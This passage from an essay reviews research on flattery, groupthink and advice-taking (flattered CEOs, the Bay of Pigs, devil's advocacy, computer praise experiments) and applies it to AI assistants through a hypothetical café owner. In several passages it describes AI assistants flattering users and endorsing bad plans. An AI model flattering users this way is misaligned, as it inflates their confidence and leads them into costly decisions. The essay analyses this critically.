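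Whether a crisis fails is an imperfect measure of whether the leader miscalculated. A leader may knowingly start a crisis with poor odds because doing nothing looks worse, and a badly misinformed leader may get lucky. If such cases are equally common in every system, they will tend to hide a real difference between systems rather than create a false one. A more serious worry is that leaders choose their own systems.

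Leaders consider their own safety when they choose a system. Well-informed officials who take part in decisions can embarrass a leader in public or, in some countries, remove him by force. Jost argues that leaders accept an integrated system only when they don't see their officials as a threat. Leaders who feel threatened tend to choose fragmentation if their survival depends on domestic politics, and silos if they also face dangers abroad. The reasoning resembles Egorov and Sonin's model of the ruler who hires a dull vizier, except that Jost's leaders may keep able officials and stop listening to them.

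This makes the statistics harder to interpret. A leader who fears his officials may also start reckless crises for another reason, such as a need to look strong, and researchers could then blame the advisory system for the effects of his insecurity. Comparing the same leader at different times helps, and this is possible because nearly two in five leaders since 1946 switched from one type of system to another. Mao had an integrated system in 1962, when China feared an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, and Jost credits it with helping him judge the danger correctly. By 1969 Mao distrusted the party's officials and had shut them out. He ambushed Soviet forces on the border, expecting Moscow to respond by easing tensions, while his diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe.

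Mao had purged Peng Dehuai three years before the invasion scare, so a ruler could have yes-men advising him on grain and still get useful advice on war. The comparison is imperfect because Mao had grown more suspicious by 1969. But it suggests that bad advice depends partly on how a ruler arranges his advisers, not only on his character.

Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, admires Jost's book but thinks it overstates how well informed officials are. Jost uses case studies to argue that leaders could have avoided their mistakes by using what the bureaucracy already knew. Mastro objects that this treats information as clear and factual, when officials often have only part of the picture and disagree about what it means. Leaders can also dismiss accurate reports because they conflict with what they already believe, as Stalin did in 1941.

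Lyndon Johnson's case supports this criticism. Jost calls Johnson's advisory system unusually fragmented for a stable democracy, and notes that several war games had indicated that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. But Johnson had read memoranda in which George Ball predicted failure, so a lack of warnings can't fully explain his decision to escalate.

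An AI assistant's user can have something like an integrated system without the risk that a ruler runs, but not just by opening a second assistant. Jost argues that adding advisers isn't enough unless they have their own information and different ways of seeing the world, as diplomats and soldiers do. For the woman with the café plan, that might mean an accountant and the former owner of one of the cafés that closed. She should also show each of them what the other and the assistant have told her. Otherwise, nobody will notice that the assistant's budget assumes twice as many customers as the former owner ever had.

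### Flattered chief executives

Better channels for information would not help a leader who is too sure of himself to use it. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) studied how chief executives become this sure of themselves. In January 2001 they surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen American public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. They also received 3,135 replies from directors and senior managers who dealt with those executives. They excluded chief executives who left within three years or about whom too few directors had replied, which left 451.

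The surveys asked colleagues to report their own ingratiation, the psychologists' term for behaviour meant to win liking, chiefly flattery and voiced agreement. On average, a colleague had exaggerated the chief executive's insight into a strategic issue 3.64 times in the past year, and had agreed with the executive's view on such an issue 3.31 times without fully sharing it. The researchers wrote to about 13 colleagues for each chief executive who replied. If the average held for all 13, a typical executive received roughly one exaggerated compliment about strategy a week.

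Most of these colleagues worked at other companies, so the executive could not fire them. But a well-connected chief executive can recommend people for board seats, jobs and exclusive clubs. Executives with many board seats, elite degrees and club memberships received more flattery, especially from people of lower standing.

Park and colleagues then followed the executives and their companies for several years:

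1. **Overrated ability.** The executives compared their own strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Their colleagues rated them on the same scale. Executives who had received more flattery rated themselves further above their colleagues' opinion of them.
2. **Failure to change.** Companies that fall behind their competitors often change strategy, for example by moving money from advertising into research or by entering a new line of business. Executives who overrated themselves did less of this over the next two years when results were poor.
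3. **Continued poor results.** Companies that changed less did worse, relative to their competitors, two years later.
4. **Dismissal.** Poor results made the board more likely to remove the executive over the following two years.

The correlation between flattery and executives' overrating of themselves was modest, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in flattery therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in overrating. The correlation between flattery and later change in strategy was also modest, at −0.29, with more flattery tending to go with less change.

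The researchers' full model gives larger effects, with an estimate of about 0.46 for the link from flattery to overrating. It also implies that a typical executive changed strategy more as results got worse, while executives who overrated themselves much more than average changed it less. At companies with poor results, raising flattery from the average by one standard deviation, to a level that about one executive in six exceeds, increased the chance of dismissal by 64%, from 10% to just over 16%, for example.

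### No less bad news

A simpler explanation for why flattered executives kept failing strategies is that nobody told them about the problems. To check this, Park and coauthors asked each executive's colleagues how many times in the past year they had given the executive negative information about the company's performance, the progress of its strategy, its competitors, its industry or outsiders' opinions of its leadership. They also asked the executives the same questions, and the two sets of answers largely agreed.

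Flattered executives received no less negative information and no more good news than the others. When the researchers accounted for this information, the link between flattery and failure to change remained strong. The harm came from inflated confidence and did not require censorship or fear.

This is more relevant to AI assistants than anything in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where fear did much of the damage. Suppose the woman's assistant tells her about both closed cafés but also praises her judgement every evening. When she opens and the takings fall short, she may blame the weather or the staff. An assistant could do this kind of harm even if it passed every test of factual accuracy.

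The result has limits. The surveys counted how often colleagues gave bad news, so a vague hint counted as much as a blunt warning. Colleagues also withheld their own opinions. One manager told the researchers about congratulating a chief executive on leading his company through a rough patch. Improving conditions in the industry might have been the real reason for the recovery, the manager said, "but I didn't mention that". The executive could have read about the industry in any newspaper, but he didn't hear that a colleague doubted whether he deserved the credit.

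Park and colleagues give several reasons why executives might not have discounted all this praise, even though they must have known what their colleagues stood to gain. Corporate flatterers are often skilful. They may present a compliment as a request for advice, or first mention a church or political party they share with the executive. Among companies with poor results, flattery was associated with even less change in strategy when it was more sophisticated. That fits the mathematical models, in which praise misleads people who don't recognise how freely the adviser gives it. An assistant that calls every idea brilliant may therefore do less harm than one that praises more selectively but no more accurately.

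The researchers also expect flattery to have the most effect where people can't easily measure their own ability. A company's profits depend on its industry and the wider economy as well as its chief executive, so the executive can usually find another explanation for a bad year. If the researchers are right, an AI assistant's praise should do less harm to a programmer, who can test the code by running it, than to someone planning a business or writing a novel.

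In one respect, executives may be easier to flatter than an assistant's users. They hear similar compliments from many people, most of them experienced managers, while an assistant is only one source. People tend to examine a claim less critically when they have heard it from several sources.

### How far to trust the survey

Executives who received a lot of flattery may have differed from the others in other ways, since it wasn't assigned at random. Perhaps vain people invite compliments and would have clung to their strategies anyway. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for how much each executive had overrated himself the year before, which they could do for 313 of them. In another check they used a measure of narcissism, and the results held both times. Colleagues also didn't consider flattered executives less able. These checks make the causal account more believable,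 but they can't rule out an unmeasured difference.

The study also measures overconfidence only as the gap between an executive's opinion of himself and his colleagues' opinion of him. An executive who rates himself higher than his colleagues do may be right, although the later results suggest that most were not. The study covers large American companies between 2001 and 2007, and the researchers doubt that its findings fully apply to countries where people boast less about individual talent.

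The researchers used one-tailed tests for the effects they had predicted. These tests look for a difference only in the expected direction, so weaker evidence can pass. Every predicted effect would also have passed the usual two-tailed test, though the complete chain from flattery to dismissal would have passed by a much smaller margin than the link from flattery to overrating.

Seeking advice from outside one's own circle may be a remedy. In a smaller result, executives who had sought strategic advice from people who weren't their friends, or whose careers had been in a different part of business, changed strategy more. Here too the cause is uncertain, because an executive who already wants to change may seek new advice, but asking an outsider takes little effort.

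### Press praise and expensive acquisitions

Newspapers can flatter an executive too. A company that buys another usually pays a premium, which is the amount above the market price of the target's shares. In a 1997 study of 106 large acquisitions, the management scholars Mathew Hayward and Don Hambrick tested whether self-important executives pay higher premiums. According to the blog post *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), they counted favourable articles about each chief executive in the business press and found that executives with more praise paid higher premiums.

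Premiums were also higher when the buyer had done well recently and when its chief executive scored high on a measure of self-importance. On average, the buyer's shareholders lost money after the acquisition, and they lost more when these signs of overconfidence were stronger and the premium was higher. These losses are evidence against the idea that celebrated executives paid more because they saw value others had missed.

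It is less clear that the articles themselves caused the overpaying. Journalists praise executives whose companies are doing well, and such companies have more money to spend. In Park and colleagues' data, favourable press coverage also went with failure to change strategy, but the link disappeared once they accounted for flattery from the executives' colleagues. Executives who get good press may also get more compliments at work, and those compliments may explain the failure to change strategy. The study did not look at acquisitions, though, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding.

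In both studies, overconfident executives relied too heavily on their own judgement, although one group did too little and the other too much. Someone who thinks highly of her business sense may rush into opening a café and later refuse to close it for the same reason.

Hayward and Hambrick also found that the link between overconfidence and premiums was stronger where the board was less able to resist, either because many of its members were the company's own managers or because the chief executive chaired it. An adviser with the power to refuse therefore seems to limit the harm. The woman with the café plan has no board, but a bank that can reject her loan application gives her some of the same protection, unless she spends her own savings instead.

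### Flattery and board seats

In an interview with the Kellogg School of Management (2012), Ithai Stern, one of the researchers behind *Set up for a Fall*, said that directors seldom challenge chief executives, even though boards had come to include more women and members of minorities. He agreed that the people who get board seats aren't necessarily the best for the job.

Flattery is part of the reason. Park and colleagues describe earlier studies by Stern and James Westphal in which managers and directors who flattered a chief executive were much more likely to get his recommendation for a seat on another company's board. This favors agreeable advisers even when no one dismisses an honest critic, because the executive recommends people he likes and he likes people who agree with him.

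Flattery partly harms others, because the flatterer goes on to advise a company that never asked for it. Similarly, a user who presses thumbs-up because an assistant agreed with her may help shape the assistant that everyone else gets.

But selection doesn't explain the main results about flattered executives. The flatterers approached the high-status executives, who were no more likely than others to appoint low-status people to their boards or to seek them out.

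### Flatterers who turn on the boss

Flattery can also harm its target by making the flatterer resentful. For *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* (2017), Keeves, Westphal and McDonald surveyed chief executives, their senior managers and journalists who covered their companies. The study included 3,895 relationships between a chief executive and a manager, according to Quartz's *Employees who flatter their bosses are more likely to resent them*.

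Managers who flattered their chief executive tended to resent him for it, and were more likely to admit that they had criticised him to journalists. Flattery felt dishonest and submissive to them, and it conflicted with their belief that they had succeeded on merit. Westphal explains in the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* that people find flattering others demeaning and then blame the person they flattered for their own behaviour.

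Some managers did this damage quietly, often anonymously, by giving journalists faint praise of the executive or making indirect remarks that reflected badly on the executive. Less favourable coverage followed. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Dark Side of Flattery* reports that resentment was greater when a white man flattered a woman or a member of a racial minority, and weaker between friends and at successful companies. Even managers who only watched a colleague flatter the boss could become resentful.

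This study also relies on surveys, and Westphal worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent evidence. An executive who treats people badly might also attract both flattery and resentment. For example, managers at the appliance maker Sunbeam may have flattered Albert Dunlap, who ran the company, because he intimidated them. They were quick to help regulators investigate him for accounting fraud, but they had reasons to dislike him whether or not they had flattered him.

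This danger has no obvious counterpart in AI, since an assistant has no pride to injure and can't go to a journalist. But the user also loses a safeguard, because human flatterers sometimes disclose what they had hidden. Dunlap's managers eventually told investigators what they knew, and a resentful courtier may reveal facts he had concealed with flattery. An assistant that praises a bad plan won't tire of doing so and report the plan's problems to someone else, such as the user's bank.

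## Groupthink: Janis's cases and later tests

Flatterers usually want something from the person they praise, but the American psychologist Irving Janis studied advisers who went wrong because they liked and respected one another and kept their doubts to themselves. In his article *Groupthink*, he defined groupthink as what happens when the members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. He expanded the article into a book in 1972 and revised the book in 1982.

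Janis's best-known example is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the plan after a series of meetings with some of the ablest people in Washington, and after the defeat he asked, "How could we have been so stupid?"

### How a close group reaches a bad decision

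In Janis's theory, groupthink starts with a close group and becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushes a favourite plan, or if it has no settled procedure for weighing options. In 1982 Janis added three more conditions: members who think alike, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, for example after a recent failure. Under these conditions members seek agreement for its own sake, which produces eight symptoms. Janis illustrated seven with examples from Kennedy's meetings and one from Pearl Harbor.

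| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers assumed they could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan began to leak. |
| Explaining away warnings | Before Pearl Harbor, the naval command in Hawaii convinced itself that Japan would never dare to attack in force. |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright told the meeting his misgivings. Kennedy went on to the next item without asking for reactions. |
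| Stereotypes of the enemy | The advisers thought obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, and that Castro was not clever enough to put down an uprising. |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's men rebut each doubt at once. When he asked members for their votes, he skipped Arthur Schlesinger, whose objections he knew. |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected strongly in a memorandum but asked only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. |
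| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely different assumptions about the plan and never compared them. |
| "Mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome facts | The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. |

A group with these symptoms considers few options, often only two. It doesn't reconsider its preferred plan when new risks appear, or look for ways to make a rejected plan work. It neglects its own experts, notices mainly the facts that support its plan and doesn't prepare for setbacks. These failures make a bad outcome more likely, though not certain. Kennedy's advisers never questioned the CIA's assumptions about Castro's air force, his army and his ability to suppress a revolt, all of which were wrong.

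Janis thought fear had little to do with this. He believed that members of a close group worry less about being punished for speaking out, but absorb the group's wish for harmony and so come to believe the plan is sound. Schlesinger doesn't fit this account well, because he kept quiet about the plan but never believed in it. The psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions involved public agreement without private belief. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, summarises his results. The Bay of Pigs, Janis's most famous case, is therefore a poor illustration of the process he thought most important.

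### What Kennedy changed before the missile crisis

In October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He consulted much the same people as before but changed how they worked. He stayed away from some meetings so that his opinions would not steer the discussion. He brought in outsiders and asked his advisers to question every part of the problem, whichever department they came from. Separate groups wrote rival plans and criticised each other's. Kennedy and his advisers settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

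Janis drew nine recommendations from this case and from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. He advised leaders not to state a preference at the start. Members should discuss the plan with trusted colleagues outside the group, and after a provisional decision they should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. At every meeting that weighs alternatives, at least one person should play devil's advocate.

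The comparison is attractive because Kennedy and most of his advisers took part in both episodes, so their personalities can't easily explain the difference. But McCauley noticed that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The group quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, and it deliberated carefully only about which one. He counted this quick agreement as groupthink, although the crisis ended well.

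McCauley also checked each case against a list of eight conditions. The Bay of Pigs met five, and so did the careful decision to blockade Cuba. Pearl Harbor, which he classed as groupthink, met three, while the successful Marshall Plan met four. The number of conditions met therefore doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. The best predictors were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted a plan, and like-minded members, but eight decisions are too few to be confident about that.

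Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs have since suggested another explanation for the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. Kennedy and Johnson seem to have judged their options mainly by the political damage each could do, and wanted above all to avoid losses that would hurt their reputations. Kennedy had inherited the invasion plan from the previous administration, and cancelling it would have let opponents call him weak. If he went ahead for that reason, a franker discussion of Castro's air force might not have stopped him.

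### Which parts of the theory survived

Tetlock, Peterson and three colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Assessing political group dynamics* (1992), using the seven cases in Janis's revised book and three others he had suggested. For each case, they sorted a set of statements about group behaviour by how well they fitted a historian's account. They then compared the result with the patterns expected of groupthink and of careful deliberation.

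The results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fit groupthink. Two American rescue missions did not: the 1975 mission for the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized, and the 1980 mission for the hostages in Iran. The Iran mission was a disaster, so a group can avoid groupthink and still fail. The agreement with Janis is weaker support than it looks, because the historians already knew the outcomes when they wrote.

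Tetlock and Peterson's team also tested the steps in Janis's model. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, agreement-seeking to the symptoms of groupthink, and those symptoms to defective decisions. Closeness and outside pressure, which Janis had stressed, added little.

Laboratory experiments lead to the same conclusion. Esser reviewed eleven of them and found little support for the idea that close groups are more prone to groupthink. In three, members of closer groups censored themselves less. The evidence about leaders was much more consistent. Groups with directive leaders generally mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, groups tended to accept a solution the leader had announced early, even though members agreed with it less in private.

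Esser thought it was too early to decide whether the theory was right. Researchers had used a different task in nearly every experiment, and their questionnaires could not reliably distinguish the eight symptoms. They also disagreed about what would count as groupthink. One of the theory's critics, writing in The Psychologist, recalls finding at least four views of what the word means. Some researchers require all eight symptoms, while others accept a majority, which makes it easier to find groupthink in any committee that failed.

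Larger comparisons of foreign policy decisions partly get round this by measuring each condition separately. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, used 19 Cold War crises in which Janis and two colleagues had already found that worse decision-making went with worse outcomes. Five conditions predicted faulty decision-making:

- leaders who were not traditionally impartial
- no tradition of methodical procedure
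- an inflated view of the group
- closed minds
- pressure to conform

Like-minded members and a recent failure did not predict it.

In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, and asked 21 experts to rate how each had affected national interests and international conflict. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to the outcomes, while stress and shortage of time mattered very little.

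Their book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extends the approach to 39 cases from nine administrations. Fulton (2010), a former American diplomat who reviewed it, counts 37 explanatory variables. Eleven described the outside situation, and only one of those was statistically significant. Structure and process mattered again, though some of their components did not. The individual results warrant caution because there are nearly as many variables as cases. Even if none of the 37 had any effect, about two would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold.

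The book's account of the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows how far the idea of groupthink has moved from Janis. Schafer and Crichlow describe the group around President George W. Bush as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". Its members shut out contrary information even though they weren't friendly with one another. Schafer and Crichlow recommend some closeness balanced by some contrary opinion. Fulton complains that they are reluctant to give up their model where their own statistics don't support it.

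Of the causes Janis proposed, later tests have found the most support for the leader's behaviour and the group's procedures, and the least for friendship among advisers, the part that made the theory famous. The support for leadership and procedures fits Jost's finding that the rules for giving advice affect how often a state fails in crises.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The devil's advocate was originally an official of the Catholic Church. From 1587 he argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Janis recommended the role to governments even though George Ball's experience under Johnson suggested that a group can listen to an official dissenter and change nothing.

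The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could be as effective as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her account of two experiments. In the first, four people who all favoured a low sum sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Each participant then read messages that appeared to come from the other three but had been written in advance by the researchers. Two of the three agreed with the participant. In some groups the third agreed too. In others he argued for a high sum, either because he apparently believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases.

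Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the opinion they already held. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her script, and one known to agree with it. Afterwards participants wrote down as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted them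 and rated their quality.

Only sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, including the one who believed what she argued. Asking her to play the part had removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

These experiments used human dissenters and measured thoughts and ideas, but did not test whether people went on to make better decisions. Still, they are a reason to expect less from the popular advice to tell an AI assistant to argue the other side. When the woman with the café plan does this, she knows the assistant is objecting because she told it to. She may spend the conversation thinking of replies and finish it more attached to the café. An objection the assistant raises in answer to a neutral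 question might unsettle her more, though she may doubt that a machine believes anything. But she can check a factual claim, such as that two cafés closed last year, whether or not the assistant is sincere.

Nemeth recommends a substitute that takes more work in an interview by Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, it has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. The benefit comes from thinking through the case against one's own decision, so a user who asks an AI assistant to write the memo will get a respectable document but skip most of the thinking.

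AI critics have had mixed results in groups. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and the facts each person saw pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool what it knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI model followed the discussion. It was not told which candidate was best. It summarised what people had said, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast.

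All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocacy, because every AI-assisted group had access to all three kinds of help. Some of the gain may also reflect more agreement, since only unanimous groups could count as correct and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous.

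A larger experiment found no such gain. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so their results don't flatly contradict each other.

An AI critic may be most useful to a person who already has doubts. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tried an AI devil's advocate in groups of senior and junior members. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Schlesinger might have welcomed such support. Another junior member thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI.

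### Whether a private chat resembles groupthink

Groupthink develops among colleagues who take one another's silence for agreement, whereas a flatterer seeks one person's favour. When Kennedy left the room, his advisers had nobody to flatter, but they could still have talked one another into a bad plan.

Real groups often combine the two. In the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, President Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran. Esser reports that the political scientist Paul 't Hart concluded the officials were complying in advance with what they thought Reagan wanted. Another researcher found that loyalty to Richard Nixon held his advisers together during Watergate, though they had little liking for one another. These groups look more like courts than like Janis's friendly committees. The finding that much of the harm comes from the leader stating a preference also suggests that some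 of what researchers call groupthink is deference to a superior.

A private exchange with one assistant is closer to flattery than to groupthink, because the assistant has only the user to please and she has no colleagues whose silence could mislead her. In one respect, though, Janis's account fits the assistant better than most court histories do. He described people who agreed out of absorbed habit rather than fear, and training gives an assistant something similar.

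The most useful remedy for both rulers and AI users is to hide their preferences. The experiments on directive leaders support Han Fei's advice to rulers to do this, and the advice applies equally to the questions users ask an AI.

### Teams whose members consult similar assistants

Suppose she has two partners, and each of the three asks an assistant about the café the night before they decide. If they all like the idea already, each assistant may agree with its user, and the partners will arrive with what look like three independent endorsements. They may also have heard the same arguments and take that as further confirmation. They would then have an illusion of unanimity, even though nobody had suppressed a doubt.

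If one partner is against the café, her assistant may agree with her too, and the three could arrive disagreeing more than before. So flattery alone should recreate groupthink only in a team that already leans one way. This is an inference, and *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) also treats the effect of private AI sessions on a team's agreement as an untested hypothesis.

Similar assistants could also make people's opinions more alike by giving them the same information. Conlon and Schwardmann studied people who decided alone. They found that people leaning in opposite directions ended up somewhat closer together after talking to an assistant, even though it favoured whatever each was inclined to do. Accuracy improved slightly on questions with a correct answer. A team could therefore lose some variety of opinion while its members' individual judgements got better.

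Losing variety is harmful when the common source is wrong. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 people in a forecasting project. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. The project may not have assigned people to teams at random, so something else could explain the difference. If sharing a source was the cause, three partners who rely on one model would face the same risk, since a fact it omits may be missing from all three conversations.

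The hiring experiment offers some reassurance. In half of the AI-assisted groups, each member had a private assistant, all running on the same model, and these groups chose correctly just as often as groups that shared one. But the assistants were instructed to improve the discussion and had no information about the candidates beyond what people said, so they could not have given three people the same flattering verdict. Unlike the shared assistant, the private assistants also did not significantly increase the number of facts that members revealed about the best candidate.

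Before opening an assistant, the café partners could each write down what they know and what worries them, then read their notes to one another. One of them may have heard from a neighbour why the last café closed, which no assistant is likely to know.

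## Laboratory experiments on flattery and power

A president who hears too much praise also has high rank, a large staff and a record of past success, any of which could make him overconfident even without flattery. Experimenters can separate these influences by randomly choosing whom to praise, or by making ordinary people feel powerful for a few minutes without praising them.

### Flattery that people recognise

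Most people think they can spot and resist flattery. If they are right, an assistant's praise should do little harm once users know how freely it praises, as the models of discounting predict.

Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) pooled the results of earlier studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked him. The effects varied with the tactic and with how transparent it seemed.

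In 2003 the management scholar Chad Higgins and his colleagues pooled studies of how ingratiation affects interview ratings, performance ratings and success at work. Ingratiation had a correlation of 0.33 with these outcomes in laboratory studies and 0.21 in workplaces, or about 11% and 4% of the variation in them. People who work together have other evidence about one another, which may be why flattery matters less at work.

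These studies mostly measure what the flatterer gains. Liking a flatterer doesn't harm a king until he believes him or gives him an army, and research on liking can't show how often kings do either.

People who receive a compliment think better of the flatterer than onlookers do. In 2002 the psychologist Roos Vonk attributed this to vanity, since people want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. Plutarch had said much the same about self-love. A more innocent explanation is also possible in everyday life, because the person praised sometimes knows that the praise is deserved and the onlooker doesn't.

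In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested whether vanity matters less when the flattery is obviously a sales pitch. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, 55 students in one study read a leaflet in which an invented department store blatantly flattered them. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their more considered opinions, then asked again three days later about their attitudes and whether they meant to shop there.

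The students took the store's motive into account when they considered their opinions, but their instant reactions stayed favourable. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, these instant reactions influenced what followed more than the considered opinions did. They also predicted delayed effects better and were more resistant to attack, according to a passage quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*.

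This result fits poorly with models in which people discount flattery completely. The woman with the café plan may tell herself that her assistant calls everything brilliant and still like the café idea a little more the next morning. But Chan and Sengupta measured the students' opinions of the shop, not of themselves, and liking a shop that flatters you is a much smaller mistake than believing you have a gift for business.

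Medical Economics reports that the effect was stronger in students who had been criticising themselves and weaker in those who had been affirming their own worth. Someone whose loan application has just been rejected may therefore be easier for an AI assistant to flatter than someone who has had a good week. An experiment about a leaflet is weak evidence for this, but it does suggest that flattery is a risk for people who doubt themselves as well as for confident rulers.

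### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether people would respond to praise from a computer, even though computers at the time plainly could not judge anyone's talent. People discount a shopkeeper's compliments because the shopkeeper wants their money, but a laboratory computer has no such motive.

Forty-one people, divided into three groups, worked with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received praise they believed was sincere. Another received praise they knew was unrelated to the quality of their work. The third received neutral feedback.

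People who knew the praise was meaningless were still in a better mood than those who received neutral feedback. They also thought they had performed better, and they rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses resembled those of people who believed the praise. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

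The most relevant result for AI sycophancy is that people thought they had done better after the computer praised them, even though they knew the praise was empty. They might have rated the computer favourably out of politeness, but rating their own work more highly is a small case of inflated confidence. If the result is reliable, a warning label on an assistant would not be enough to protect its users.

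With about 14 people per group, however, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of roughly 1.1 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed a real difference between sincere praise and flattery, so the similarity between those two groups is weak evidence that people ignored what they had been told about the praise. Fogg and Nass also had no group that was flattered by a person, and relied on earlier psychological research for their comparison with human flattery.

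A later experiment reproduced only part of the result. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), Eun-Ju Lee had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, and others also received compliments. Flattery improved opinions of the computer and its performance only among women, and only when it came as text with a cartoon character rather than in a synthetic voice.

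Lee also found that flattery made people more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. Discounting seems to have worked here, perhaps too well, since a suspicious player may also reject a correct answer. The two experiments are compatible if praise can make people feel better about their work while lowering their trust in whoever gives it. If so, an assistant's compliments would be a poor way to persuade users of a fact but might still leave them too pleased with their own plans.

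Unlike either computer, a present-day assistant can praise specific details of a user's work. Praise that mentions the café's opening hours and the wording of its menu seems to come from careful reading, so users have less reason to dismiss it than a stock compliment. We therefore can't use the experiments on older computers to estimate how strongly today's assistants affect users.

### Whether power makes people ignore advice

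Power alone may also have caused some of what has been blamed on flattery. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues proposed that power makes people more confident in their own judgement, so they listen less to advice.

To measure how much people listen, researchers ask for an estimate, show them someone else's and let them revise their own. They then calculate:

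weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student guesses that a university charges $30,000 a year, and an adviser says $40,000. If the student settles on $32,500, the student has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives it a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives it a weight of 1. Most people give advice a weight below 0.5, although 0.5 is usually a good choice when two people are about equally well informed, because their errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel out.

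See and colleagues began by asking 208 people about to start a business degree how much power they had at work, for example over bonuses and hiring, and how confident they were in their judgement. An average of four co-workers per person then rated how much that person took colleagues' opinions into account. Co-workers reported that people with more power took less advice, but the correlation was weak (−0.09) and could have been due to chance. The relation became statistically significant once the researchers controlled for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader.

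In a second study, 63 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities and then saw the correct answers, presented as another student's estimates. Students who described themselves as more powerful in their relationships gave the advice less weight, with a correlation of −0.33. Since powerful people may differ from others in many ways, neither study could show that power was the cause.

In the third study, See and colleagues therefore manipulated how powerful people felt. They asked 254 adults online to guess the value of the coins in three jars. Each participant then spent two minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, a time when they lacked it, or what they had eaten over the past three days. Afterwards they saw a second set of estimates, which were again correct, and could change their own.

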